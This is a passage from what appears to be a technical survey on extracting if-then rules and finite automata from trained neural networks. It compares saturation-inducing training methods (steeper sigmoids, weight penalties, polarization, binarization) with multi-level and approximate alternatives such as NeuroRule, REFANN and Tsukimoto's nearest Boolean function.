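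Researchers usually describe these networks by finite automata instead of if-then rules. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For example, two states are enough to track whether the number of 1s read so far in a string is even or odd. Researchers extract an automaton from a network by dividing the possible hidden activations into regions and treating each region as a state. This method has the same weakness as reading a unit as on or off, because it ignores differences between activations in the same region.

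In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1994; journal version 1996) worked in the opposite direction, starting with an automaton and building a sigmoid network that behaves the same way on strings of any length. The network has one hidden unit for each state, an output unit, and a separate set of links for each input symbol. If a symbol takes the automaton from state A to state B, a link of weight H from A's unit turns on B's unit, and a link of weight −H from A's unit to itself turns A's unit off. Every unit has a bias of −H/2.

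If we ignore interference from other units, a unit that receives the activation a over a link of weight H gets the new activation

logistic(H × a − H/2)

An activation of exactly 0.5 stays at 0.5. Near that point, each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about H/4, so small distances shrink if H is below 4 and grow if it is above 4. With H = 3, an activation that starts at 1 falls to 0.82 after one step, 0.59 after five and 0.52 after ten, so it gradually stops showing which state the network was in. With H = 6, it falls to 0.95, then 0.94, and settles at 0.93. Any activation above 0.5 moves towards 0.93 and any below 0.5 towards 0.07, so each step corrects small errors from the one before.

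KBANN's initial weight of 4 lies exactly on this boundary. In a long chain of KBANN rules with one condition each, an activation of 1 would fall to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.78, and then drift slowly towards 0.5. The on/off reading would remain correct, but its margin would keep shrinking.

The condition H > 4 is necessary but not sufficient, because units that are off still have activations slightly above 0. If many of them link to the same unit, their small contributions may add up and turn it on. Omlin and Giles prove that a network for an automaton with n states works on strings of any length if two limits hold even in the worst case. Units that should be off must have activations below 1/(2n), and units that should be on must have activations above (3 + 1/H)/4. The first limit ensures that n contributions from off units, each multiplied by H, add up to less than H/2, which the bias can cancel.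 The second ensures that an active unit's signal is strong enough to overcome the bias and any negative contribution.

For one automaton with 100 states, this worst-case calculation guaranteed correct behaviour at H = 13.8, but much smaller weights were enough in practice. Omlin and Giles tested random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and the networks made no errors once H was above about 6, whatever their size. They also found unusual automata for which H had to grow with the number of states.

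Omlin and Giles showed that sigmoid units can keep discrete states apart indefinitely, but they chose the weights themselves. They did not claim that training would find such weights, and they noted that the states of trained networks can deteriorate over long strings.

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues that some recurrent networks have no finite set of states to extract. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation, but in some networks nearly identical activations move apart exponentially. Kolen started one such network, with three hidden units and an output of either A or B, from 1,000 points within 0.01 of their common centre. At first every point gave the same output. After 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps the points had spread over the whole range of activations that the network can reach.

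If an extraction method put all 1,000 points in one state, that state would sometimes lead to A and sometimes to B for no apparent reason. Smaller regions only delay the problem. If the distance between two points doubles at each step, making the regions a thousand times smaller adds only about ten steps before the points separate.

Kolen also objects that the choice of regions can determine what kind of machine an observer finds. He imagines a dot moving steadily around a circle while an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The notes alternate between runs of "left" and runs of "right" of nearly equal length. A machine that recognises these sequences for every possible speed of the dot must count without limit, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences belong to a still more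 complex class of languages, although the dot moves in the same way.

Kolen accepts that grouping activations can work in feed-forward networks, where each layer keeps neighbouring points close together and the number of layers is fixed. He also accepts it when the network is only a means of finding an automaton and isn't needed afterwards. He objects to it as a way of understanding how the network itself works. One response, by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth in 1993, was to use a step function for the network's states and keep the smooth function only for training. Their network has discrete states, so the extracted automaton doesn't depend on rounding.

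Kolen's problem can be avoided on some tasks. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple test languages. Using more data for extraction improved the results. But a small automaton can recognise each of these languages perfectly, so the networks were likely to learn something close to discrete states. The result therefore doesn't show how common Kolen's problem is on tasks that no small automaton can solve.

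## Can a network be made to saturate, and what does that cost?

Ordinary training often leaves hidden units with graded activations, so several researchers changed the network so that its units could be treated as on or off. They made its sigmoids steeper, restricted its weights, penalised graded activations or used threshold units from the start. Any of these changes can make the on/off description accurate, but the changed network may make more errors, need more links, or produce different outputs from the network people wanted to explain.

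### Steeper sigmoids

A logistic unit's activation depends on s × net, so raising the slope s from 1 to 5 has the same effect as multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 5. The magnitude of net input needed to bring the activation within 0.05 of 0 or 1 falls from 2.94 to 0.59, and with s = 100 it is 0.03. A steeper sigmoid narrows the range of net inputs that give graded activations but does not eliminate it.

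Steepening the sigmoids in a trained network can change its answers, as it did in the "at least 3 of 4" network. Training with steep sigmoids from the start, as Fu did, avoids this.

The drawback is slower learning once a unit has moved away from the middle of its range. The weight changes are proportional to the sigmoid's slope at the current net input, which is s × a(1 − a) for an activation a:

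| Net input | Slope with s = 1 | Slope with s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

At a net input of 2, the steeper unit's response to errors is more than 400 times weaker. If the unit is on when it should be off, training may take a very long time to correct it. Raising the steepness s gradually reduces this risk, because most units have time to settle on the correct side before they saturate. Towell, Craven and Shavlik did this in 1991 with the hidden units they had added to their splice-junction network.

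### Retraining only the biases

MofN makes the sigmoids steeper after training, then adjusts the network to compensate. By then it has grouped links of similar weight, given each link its group's average weight, and removed groups that can never affect whether the unit is on. To find other groups to remove, Towell and Shavlik run the training examples through the network and set each group's contribution to zero in turn. If this never changes the unit's state, they delete the group.

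These changes can shift when a unit turns on, and the simplified network may make far more errors than the original. Towell and Shavlik therefore freeze the remaining weights, set s to 5 or more and retrain only the biases by backpropagation. This is much quicker than the original training because the network usually has less than a tenth of its links left and only the biases can change.

The KBANN unit that stayed off although all five of its conditions held illustrates both adjustments. Setting s = 5 raises the activations of the conditions from 0.88 to almost exactly 1, so the net input becomes 2 and the unit turns on, as the rule requires. If the rest of the network depended on this unit being off, retraining would have to lower its bias from −18 to below −20 to keep it off.

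Backpropagation ordinarily trains a network towards the correct classes of the training examples. If MofN retrains the biases this way, its rules move towards the right answers even where the original network was wrong. This would explain why MofN's rules agreed with the network even less often than SUBSET's did on the examples the network got wrong, since SUBSET has no retraining step. But deleting weak links could have the same effect.

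The adjustments did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On new promoter examples, Towell and Shavlik found no significant difference between the MofN rules and the networks they came from, and on splice junctions the rules did slightly better. However, these were KBANN networks, whose structure was already based on rules.

### Weights of −6, 0 and 6

In *GDS* (1994), Blasig changed the training so that each unit's weights would translate directly into a rule. The method pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3, such as −9, −3 or 3.

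These values keep the net input away from zero. If every input is 0 or 1, each link contributes −6, 0 or 6, so the contributions add up to a multiple of 6. Adding an odd multiple of 3 always gives another odd multiple of 3. The net input can therefore be −9, −3, 3 or 9, for example, but never between −3 and 3. The same holds if the inputs are −1 or 1.

At a net input of 3, a logistic unit's activation is 0.953, within 0.05 of its upper limit of 1. Blasig used the hyperbolic tangent, which reaches 0.995 at the same net input.

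Each unit also corresponds to a single m-of-n rule, because all its non-zero weights have the same size. Suppose a unit has weights 6, 6 and −6 on inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃. With a bias of −3, it is on if at least 2 of {x₁, x₂, not x₃} are true. With a bias of −9, all three must be true.

In the next layer the inputs are hidden activations, which are not exactly at their limits. A logistic activation of 0.953 falls short of 1 by 0.047, and a weight of 6 turns this into a shortfall of 0.28. Ten such links cannot cross a margin of 3, but eleven can. If eleven hidden units each have a net input of 3 and feed an output unit with a bias of −63, the output's net input is

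11 × 6 × 0.9526 − 63 = −0.13

With threshold units it would be 3, so the rule is wrong. The hyperbolic tangent is safer, because each link is off by only about 0.03 and it would take more than a hundred links to cross the margin. Blasig's largest hidden layer had 20 units, which can shift an output's net input by at most 0.6. So if the weights and biases have exactly the prescribed values, treating such a network's units as on or off gives the correct result for every Boolean input, which a high saturation score alone could not guarantee.

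The difficulty is getting the weights there without ruining what the network learns. Blasig minimised

total error = classification error + λ × penalty

The penalty for a weight w is |w| if |w| is below a cutoff θ, which pushes the weight towards 0, and otherwise the distance from |w| to 6. For a bias, the penalty is the distance from its size to 3. A unit that needs a larger bias can get it from extra inputs that are always 1, whose weights have the same penalty as other weights.

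All weights start between −0.5 and 0.5, and θ starts at 1.5, so at first the penalty pushes every weight towards 0. Only weights needed for the task grow past θ, and they then move quickly to 6 or −6. Blasig lowered θ by 0.5% after about every 100 examples. The penalty's strength, λ, started at 0. It rose in small steps while the classification error was below a chosen tolerance and fell when the error exceeded it, so the network learned the task before the penalty had much effect.

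To decide when to stop, Blasig rounded all the weights and biases to their prescribed values and tested the rounded network on examples held back for this purpose. This measures the accuracy of the rules that people will read.

On splice junctions, the method hardly affected overall accuracy:

| Method | Error on non-junctions | Error on exon–intron junctions | Error on intron–exon junctions | Total error |
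|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasig's method | 6.71% | 4.43% | 9.24% | 6.75% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 5.29% | 5.74% | 10.75% | 6.77% |
| KBANN | 4.62% | 7.56% | 8.47% | 6.32% |

Exons are the stretches of DNA that the cell keeps, and introns are the stretches it cuts out. Blasig refers readers to a data repository for the other methods' results, so the methods may not have been trained on the same examples, and small differences between their results mean little. The network started with about 5,000 weights and biases and ended with only 61 non-zero weights and three hidden units. One of these units is on if at least four of the next five DNA letters match the pattern G, T, A, any letter, G.

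In the second test, Blasig's method predicted whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months. Its error was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, but the test set had only about 45 examples, so the gap is roughly two predictions. The ordinary network also received the economic figures directly, while Blasig's method had to convert them to Boolean inputs. Some of any real loss of accuracy could come from that conversion.

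### Rounding weights to the nearest rule

In *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky changed the weights in jumps. Their network, RuleNet, learns rules for rearranging strings of four symbols, as well as the symbol categories those rules use. For example, a rule might swap the first two symbols if the first belongs to one category and the third to another.

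It alternates between ordinary training and rounding:

1. RuleNet starts with the units for one rule and trains for 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples.
2. It replaces the learned weights with the closest set that corresponds exactly to a rule.
3. It adds the units for another rule and resumes training from the rounded weights.

The cycle ends when the rules cover all the training examples. In one run, RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes, three covering 52% after 12,000, and five covering all of them after 20,000.

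The permitted weights follow the same pattern as Alexander and Mozer's templates. Each condition has a weight of φ, which can be any positive number, and the bias is −0.5φ if one condition is enough or −1.5φ if two must hold.

Blasig would also allow these weights and biases when φ = 6. But McMillan and colleagues did not fix φ. If φ is 1, the net input can be as small as 0.5, where the logistic function gives 0.62. Rounding the weights to match a rule therefore does not by itself make the units saturate. McMillan and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the category units towards 0 or 1.

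They tested RuleNet on 14 artificial problems, each generated from between two and eight rules. In almost every run that found a complete set of rules, these were exactly the rules that had generated the data, and in the others they were equivalent. On four problems, they compared RuleNet with an ordinary network on new examples:

| Number of rules | RuleNet correct | Ordinary network correct |
|---|---|---|
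| 8 | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 100% | 14% |
| 5 | 100% | 35% |

Both networks got every training example right, but they were trained on only about 5% of the possible examples. There were many ways to fit those examples, and forcing the weights to match rules helped RuleNet find one that also worked on the rest. This is the most favourable case for restricting a network, because the designers knew what kind of rule had produced the data.

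RuleNet did less well on a language task with no known set of rules. The task was to identify, for example, that "the boy" is the one acting in "The boy broke the window" but "the rock" is the instrument in "The rock broke the window". Six rules covered 97% of the 152 training sentences and gave the right answer for 84% of 1,307 new ones. Towell and Shavlik had a similar concern about related work by RuleNet's developers, which restricted each weight to zero or one large positive value. They found this useful for artificial problems such as MONKS but thought it might be too restrictive for real ones.

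### Penalising graded activations

Restricting the weights is an indirect way to make activations extreme. González and colleagues retrained networks that had already learned their task, this time penalising graded activations directly. They call this polarization. Their hidden units used the hyperbolic tangent, so the penalty was meant to push activations towards −1 or 1.

For each hidden unit, they calculated ρ̂, the average size of its activation over all the examples, ignoring the sign. They then added this penalty to the training error:

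penalty = ρ log(ρ / ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ̂))

Here ρ is the desired average, which they set to 0.99. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with ρ and ρ̂ treated as probabilities. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.64 when ρ̂ is 0.5, 0.31 at 0.7, 0.07 at 0.9 and zero at 0.99.

A second number, β, controls how much the penalty counts. González and colleagues started with β = 0 and raised it in steps of 0.1, retraining the network after each step. If accuracy fell, they restored the last saved weights. They therefore polarized the network only as far as they could without losing accuracy on the examples.

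Like Rakitianskaia and Engelbrecht's measure of saturation, the penalty uses an average, so it can be small even if a unit takes a middle value on a few examples. A unit that is always at 0.99 also incurs no penalty, although its output carries no information about the input.

Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* uses a penalty that avoids the second problem. The penalty falls as the hidden activations for different examples move further apart. For a single unit, minimising it amounts to maximising the variance of the unit's activation, which is largest when half the examples are at 0 and half at 1. A unit that is always on has no variance, so it does not lower the penalty. But a unit that detects something rare lowers it only slightly, because its variance is small even if its activation is perfectly binary.

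In each test, Huynh trained one network with the penalty and one without, from the same starting weights, and averaged the results over 100 runs:

| Problem | Rules without penalty | Rules with penalty | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy waveforms | 70 | 42 | 85.17% | 85.51% |
| Yeast proteins | 91 | 75 | 51.88% | 51.95% |
| Nursery applications | 192 | 137 | 87.89% | 87.45% |
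| Splice junctions | 567 | 268 | 91.97% | 90.36% |

The rule sets became 17% to 53% smaller, and the largest loss of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points. On a fifth problem, classifying parts of images, accuracy fell whenever Huynh made the penalty strong enough to reduce the number of rules, so that problem is not in the table. The extraction method could divide a unit's range into more than two intervals where necessary, so these results do not depend on every unit becoming binary.

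Huynh also removed unnecessary links after training. For splice junctions, an average of 240 of 482 links remained in the ordinary networks, compared with 441 in the networks trained with the penalty. The penalty made the activations easier to describe, but the networks needed more inputs to produce them.

### Polarization or fewer links?

González and colleagues found the same conflict and studied it more closely. They built twenty data sets from Boolean functions with six to fourteen inputs. One function was parity with eight inputs. They made the other nineteen by joining randomly chosen inputs with "and" and "or", sometimes negating a group. Each network had three hidden layers. The first had twice as many units as there were inputs, the third had two units, and the second was midway between them in size. With eight inputs, the layers had 16, 9 and 2 units.

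The networks were trained on every possible input until they got every answer right. Any mistake in the extracted rules was therefore also a disagreement with the network, so the rules' accuracy and fidelity were the same.

They compared networks they did not retrain, networks they removed links from, and networks they polarized before removing links. They tried removing each link in turn, retrained the network, and kept the change if accuracy fell by no more than 1%. They started with links whose neighbours were mostly still in place, so that no unit would keep too many links. For the polarized networks, they kept applying the activation penalty while removing links.

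They then used DeepRED to extract rules, once letting it choose any cutoffs for the hidden activations and once allowing only zero, the midpoint of the range:

| Retraining | Effect on links | Effect on activations | Accuracy with cutoffs only at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | no significant fall |
| Removing links | many removed | more evenly spread over the range | clear fall |
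| Polarization, then removing links | considerably fewer removed | closer to −1 and 1 | no significant fall |

When DeepRED could choose any cutoffs, accuracy was much the same for all three kinds of network. The problem appeared only when units in networks with fewer links but no polarization had to be read as on or off. González and colleagues explain that removing links concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, so each unit must distinguish more cases and needs more than two levels.

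More surprisingly, reading units as on or off caused no significant loss in networks without retraining, although nobody had polarized them. One likely reason is that the first hidden layer had twice as many units as there were inputs, so information that one unit loses through rounding may still be available from another. In these experiments, polarization mainly prevented a problem that removing links had created.

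DeepRED learns new rules from the rounded activations, so it can choose the units that remain informative and ignore the others. This tests whether the on/off states contain enough information, which is less demanding than requiring the original weights to work with them. The result therefore does not show that threshold units could have replaced the original hidden units without changing the networks' answers.

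For three of the twenty functions, including parity, at least one experiment did not finish, in some cases because DeepRED could not build any rules with cutoffs only at zero. González and colleagues left unfinished comparisons out of their significance tests, so the tests may exclude some of the cases where the on/off reading worked worst.

Even a polarized network could contain a unit with more than two meaningful levels. One function was true if x₁, x₃ and x₅ were all true, or if x₂ was true and x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ were all false. In the rules from the polarized network, a single unit in the second hidden layer distinguished both cases from the rest. Its activation was at most −0.99 in the first case and above 0.88 in the second, and the function was false for activations in between, so no single cutoff on this unit can separate true from false.

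Retraining made the rules for the first hidden layer much simpler. In the original network for this function, describing one condition on a hidden unit took five alternative combinations of inputs. After polarization and link removal, no such condition involved more than two inputs.

It also helped the rules generalise. When DeepRED used only a quarter of the possible inputs to extract rules, those from polarized networks with fewer links were more accurate on the remaining inputs than C4.5's own rules for 14 of 19 functions, and for 16 of 19 when cutoffs were only at zero. Rules from networks with fewer links but no polarization were more accurate than C4.5's for 16 of 20 functions when DeepRED could choose the cutoffs. Rules from networks without any retraining did not differ significantly in accuracy from C4.5's.

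This suggests that most of the improvement came from removing links. In the thesis behind the study, *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) also credits extreme activations with making extraction easier. But the published comparison includes no polarized networks that kept all their links, so it cannot show how much polarization helps on its own.

Neither kind of retraining solved the parity problem that had prompted the study. The networks computed parity perfectly, but the extracted rules were still right on at most half of the inputs that DeepRED had not used. Removing links helped slightly, and González and colleagues left the problem for future work.

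### Units that are binary by construction

Using threshold units from the start lets the hidden units be read as on or off without rounding, whatever the weights are. However, a threshold function has no useful slope for backpropagation.

A common solution is to use a surrogate gradient. The network calculates its answers with threshold units, but backpropagation uses the slope of a smoother function in place of theirs. Suppose a threshold unit has a net input of 0.3 and is on when it should be off. Its true slope is zero, so the weights would never change. The logistic function has a slope of 0.24 there, and using that slope lowers the net input a little at each step until it falls below zero and the unit turns off. The answer doesn't improve until then, so training has less reliable guidance than in an ordinary network.

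Bologna's DIMLP (discretized interpretable multilayer perceptron) uses a staircase transfer function only in the first hidden layer, where each unit receives a single input. The function's output jumps from one fixed level to the next as the input grows. Changing an input within a step has no effect on later layers, so the network's answer can change only where an input crosses the edge of a step, and conditions such as "age > 40" can describe those edges exactly. The later layers can keep their sigmoids because the rules don't need to treat those units as on or off.

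Binarized networks go further and use two-valued activations throughout most of the network, often with two-valued weights as well. Their main purpose is to save memory and computing time. González and colleagues mention the computation needed to classify new examples as one disadvantage of continuous activations. On large image-recognition tasks, binarized networks were at first much less accurate than ordinary ones, but later designs closed much of the gap. Many of these designs keep non-binary values in the first and last layers or pass them along extra connections between layers, so the network as a whole is not purely Boolean.

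A fully binarized unit is easy to translate into a rule, but the rule may be hard to understand. Suppose all n inputs and their weights are −1 or 1. Each input that matches the sign of its weight adds 1 to the net input, and every other input subtracts 1. The unit is on if more than (n − b)/2 inputs match, where b is the bias. This single m-of-n rule describes the unit perfectly, but with 500 inputs and a bias of zero, it is "at least 251 of these 500 conditions are true".

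Blasig's method avoids such long rules by allowing weights of 0 and pushing most weights to that value. Saturation makes a rule correct, but the rule is short only if there are few links, and the experiments by Huynh and by González and colleagues suggest that achieving both can be hard.

### Do the rules still explain the right network?

Most of these techniques must be applied during training or change the network afterwards. Craven objects that this avoids the original problem. Every training method favours some solutions over others, and one that forces units to saturate may favour worse ones. If an ordinary network is the best model for a task, rules from a specially trained network do not explain that model.

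Thrun adds that requiring special training would exclude most existing networks, because their designers had hardly considered rule extraction. It would also discourage distributed representations, in which many units with graded activations jointly represent a concept. Researchers have often credited such representations with helping networks generalise.

The reply is that many users don't need an explanation of any particular network. A biologist looking for the pattern that marks a splice junction wants accurate rules, and if a network with 61 links yields them as well as one with 5,000, the smaller network is better. Blasig's splice-junction results support this reply. RuleNet shows that restrictions can improve accuracy when they suit the task, though Huynh's failure with images shows that they don't always suit it.

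The reply does not work if a network is already in use. When a hospital wants to know why its diagnostic system recommended an operation, rules from another, equally accurate network may give a different reason or even recommend something else. Two networks with error rates of 6.75% and 6.77% could disagree on as many as 13.5% of cases if they never made the same mistake, so their answers have to be compared directly.

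Retraining the existing network is a compromise, because it starts from the weights that people want to understand. In experiments by González and colleagues, the retrained networks gave almost the same answers as the originals, because the originals were right on every possible input and retraining was allowed to reduce accuracy only slightly. Most real tasks have too many possible inputs to check them all. The hidden units may also have changed roles during retraining, so even if the two networks' answers agree, the rules for individual units describe only the retrained network.

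Blasig points out that if training cannot reduce both the classification error and the penalty, Boolean if-then rules may be the wrong kind of description for the task. A method that lets hidden units have more than two levels may then work better than a stronger penalty.

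## What did later methods use instead of one on/off threshold?

Reading a logistic unit as on or off is least accurate when its activation is 0.5, because that is equally far from 0 and 1. For a hyperbolic tangent unit, the midpoint is 0. The alternatives can therefore be usefully compared by how they handle a midpoint activation.

| Approach | What happens to an activation at the midpoint |
|---|---|
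| Several levels | The average of a group of nearby activations replaces it |
| Three straight lines | It stays the same |
| A gap between true and false | The unit counts as neither |
| Nearest Boolean function | It becomes 0 or 1, which are equally close |
| Ranges of activations | It stays the same, as part of a range |
| Learning from the network's answers | The method never looks at it |

### Several levels per unit

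NeuroRule finds the levels of each hidden unit from the training examples. Lu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The first example's activation starts a group.
2. Each later activation joins the nearest group if it lies within a distance ε of the activation that started the group. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. The average of each group replaces the activations in it.
4. The network classifies the training examples again using these averages. If its accuracy falls below a chosen level, the procedure starts again with a smaller ε.

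The accuracy check can catch the error in the "at least 3 of 4" network, whose hidden units have activations of 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the first example is 0000. The activation of 0.38 then joins the group that 0.18 started, while 0.62 starts its own. Over all 16 inputs, the two groups have averages of 0.31 and 0.62. Using these averages wrongly turns the output on for 1100 and 0011, and accuracy falls to 87.5%. If we require 90%, the procedure has to reduce ε. At 0.15 it finds three levels, and every answer is right. But if 1100 and 0011 were missing from the training examples, two levels would pass the check.

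In Lu and colleagues' worked example, ε was 0.6 and the three hidden units had three, two and three levels. That gives 18 combinations, compared with eight for on/off units. With this ε, no unit could have more than four levels, because the activations that start groups must be more than 0.6 apart in a range of length 2.

Not all of these levels were necessary. The first unit's levels were −1, 0 and 1, but 0 and 1 lead to the same answer in every combination, so two levels would have been enough. The third unit did need its middle level of 0.24. The artificial records had ages spread evenly from 20 to 80 and salaries from 20,000 to 150,000, so we can estimate how many people the rules would misclassify if this unit had a single threshold. Counting 0.24 as high, as the usual threshold of 0 does, would misclassify people under 40 who earn between 50,000 and 75,000, about 6% of the population.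 Counting it as low would misclassify only people aged 60 or over who earn less than 25,000, about 1%.

With all its activation levels, NeuroRule recovered the exact definition used to generate the records, in four rules and a default rule. C4.5 produced 18 rules for the same problem.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) presented a closely related method. According to Craven, they retrained the network after grouping the activations, to compensate for the change. NeuroRule instead narrows the groups, which keeps the original weights but may leave more activation levels to describe. Retraining can make wider groups work, but the rules then describe the retrained network.

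More levels per unit also mean more combinations. Ten on/off units have 1,024 combinations, while ten units with three levels have 59,049. CRED and DeepRED, which also allow several thresholds per unit, avoid listing every combination by learning decision trees. Instead, the two grouping methods remove as many links and units as they can before extracting rules.

A unit may still have too many inputs for a short description of each level. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) handles this by training a new, smaller network to predict the unit's level from its inputs, with one output for each level. The method then prunes this network and extracts rules from it, splitting its hidden units too if necessary. Lu and colleagues rarely needed this step, but they did for a genetics problem with 60 attributes. The new network only approximates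 the unit it describes, so each split can add errors.

### Three straight lines

Levels work less well if a network predicts a number, such as a price, instead of a class. A network with one on/off hidden unit can predict only two different numbers, and a network with one three-level unit can predict only three. *Opening the Neural Network Black Box* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) introduced REFANN for such networks. It replaces the hyperbolic tangent curve with three straight lines.

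The middle line passes an input on unchanged, so a net input of 0.3 gives an activation of 0.3. Each outer line touches the curve at the largest net input in the training examples, xₘ, or at −xₘ. The lines meet at x₀ and −x₀, where

x₀ = (tanh(xₘ) − xₘ × (1 − tanh²(xₘ))) / tanh²(xₘ)

If xₘ is 3, the lines meet at inputs of 0.98 and −0.98. An activation of 0 stays 0, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.55. The error is largest where the lines meet. At an input of 0.98, the approximation gives 0.98 instead of the true activation of 0.75. The error never exceeds 0.24, however large xₘ is, whereas a threshold unit that outputs −1 or 1 is off by almost 1 near the midpoint.

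Once we know which line each hidden unit is on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Each rule therefore has a condition that picks out a region of inputs and a linear formula for the output in that region. H hidden units can produce up to 3ᴴ regions, or 6,561 for eight units, so REFANN works best when few units remain after pruning.

In one example, Setiono and colleagues predicted the performance of computer processors with a network that started with eight hidden units and was pruned to one. The remaining unit's net inputs fell on only two of the three lines, which gave two rules. One more unit of cache memory raises predicted performance by 0.31 under the rule for less powerful machines and by 1.37 under the rule for more powerful ones. The outer line has a slope of 0.2256, so we can calculate that it touches the curve at an activation of −0.88. Even at that point,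 the hidden unit was not saturated, if saturation means being within 0.05 of a limit.

The table gives the average error on test cases for this problem and for predicting how many miles a car travels on a gallon of fuel:

| Model | Processor performance | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 11.52 | 2.03 |
| REFANN's rules | 13.02 | 2.07 |
| Linear regression | 35.44 | 2.85 |

The straight-line approximations reduced accuracy somewhat on the processor problem and very little on the car problem. But the test sets had only 21 processors and 40 cars, and Setiono and colleagues chose these problems partly because so few hidden units were left.

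REFANN's conditions can be hard to read. The first processor rule, for example, applies when a weighted sum of four features is below about 111,189. An optional step uses C4.5 to replace such sums with simple conditions, such as maximum memory of at most 24,000 and cache memory of at most 142. On the processor problem, this didn't change the test error.

### A gap between true and false

Garcez and colleagues use two thresholds, which leave some activations neither true nor false. Activations range from −1 to 1, and they choose a minimum between 0 and 1. A unit is true if its activation is above the minimum and false if it is below the negative of the minimum. A unit in between satisfies no condition in a rule.

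The proof that the method's rules are sound and complete applies to regular networks and relies on an ordering of the inputs. Roughly, each input of a regular network can push the output in only one direction. If every input pushes the output up and the output is on for 1110, it must also be on for 1111. The method can therefore test some inputs on the whole network and infer the outputs for others. It doesn't have to interpret the hidden activations, so it doesn't matter that they are graded.

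In other networks, an input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Garcez and colleagues have to divide these networks into regular parts and combine the rules from each part. The combined rules are still sound, but they are no longer guaranteed to be complete.

For the combined rules to be sound, they must hold for every activation that counts as true or false, including the least favourable. The "at least 3 of 4" network shows what this costs. All its weights are positive, so we wouldn't need to divide it, but we can do so as an illustration. If the minimum activation is 0.2, a logistic unit is true above 0.6 and false below 0.4. The output is on when 4h₁ + 4h₂ exceeds 3.5:

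| Hidden units | Number of inputs | Possible values of 4h₁ + 4h₂ | Safe conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 9 | 0 to 3.2 | off |
| One true, one false | 6 | 2.4 to 5.6 | none |
| Both true | 1 | 4.8 to 8 | on |

These rules classify ten of the 16 inputs, all correctly, and leave six undecided. The ordinary on/off reading classifies all 16 but gets two wrong. The gap removes those two errors of commission, but the rules do not identify four inputs that turn the unit on (errors of omission) or two that leave it off.

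If we raise the minimum to 0.3, a logistic unit must be above 0.65 to count as true, and neither hidden unit ever is. The rules then cover only the input 0000. A network with saturated units would lose much less coverage.

### The nearest Boolean function

In *Extracting rules from trained neural networks*, Tsukimoto (2000) approximates each unit with a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of true-or-false inputs. The method works for any unit whose transfer function only rises or only falls, and needs no special training.

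To find the nearest Boolean function, we calculate the unit's activation for each combination of inputs and choose the function with the smallest sum of squared differences. For the first hidden unit of the "at least 3 of 4" network, the calculation is:

| x₁ and x₂ | Activation | "x₁ and x₂" | "x₁ or x₂" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
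| 11 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The nearest function is "x₁ and x₂". Each row contributes separately to the sum, so the nearest function has a 1 wherever the activation is above 0.5 and a 0 wherever it is below. For a single unit with true-or-false inputs, this gives the same result as an ordinary threshold. The justification is different, because we can look for the nearest Boolean function without assuming that the unit is saturated.

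Replacing each unit with its nearest Boolean function can still give a wrong rule when we combine the functions. The output unit's activation is 0.03 when both hidden units are 0, 0.62 when one is 1, and 0.99 when both are 1, so its nearest function is "h₁ or h₂". Substituting the hidden units' functions gives "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", which is wrong on the same two inputs as before. Approximating the whole network at once would give the right rule, because the network's output is above 0.5 exactly when at least three inputs are true. But that requires computing the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of the network's inputs.

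Even a single unit can have too many inputs to list every combination. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, notes that the direct approximation takes exponential time and presents a polynomial algorithm instead. A patent, Tsukimoto (2002), *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, describes the function that the algorithm starts from. For the hidden unit above, it is

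0.18 + 0.20x₁ + 0.20x₂ + 0.05x₁x₂

This formula gives the unit's activation for all four combinations, apart from rounding. The algorithm uses the coefficients to generate the terms of the Boolean function, such as "x₁ and x₂", one at a time. For a sigmoid unit, we can check a term by assuming the worst case for the inputs it leaves out, as in the SUBSET method. If we allow up to three conditions per term, a unit with 20 inputs needs at most 1,350 checks, compared with over a million input combinations.

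The 1997 paper also extends the method to continuous inputs. A condition can then be partly satisfied, in direct or reverse proportion to a variable, so a value of 0.5 half-satisfies both "x" and "not x". The rules keep these graded values, but they are no longer ordinary true-or-false rules.

*Extracting boolean and probabilistic rules from trained neural networks* starts from networks that already consist of threshold units, so it doesn't need to round activations. One of its two algorithms produces Boolean functions. For certain kinds of unit, such as majority votes, these are much shorter than the functions an earlier algorithm produces. The other algorithm produces probabilistic rules that relate some of the inputs to the output.

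### Ranges of activations

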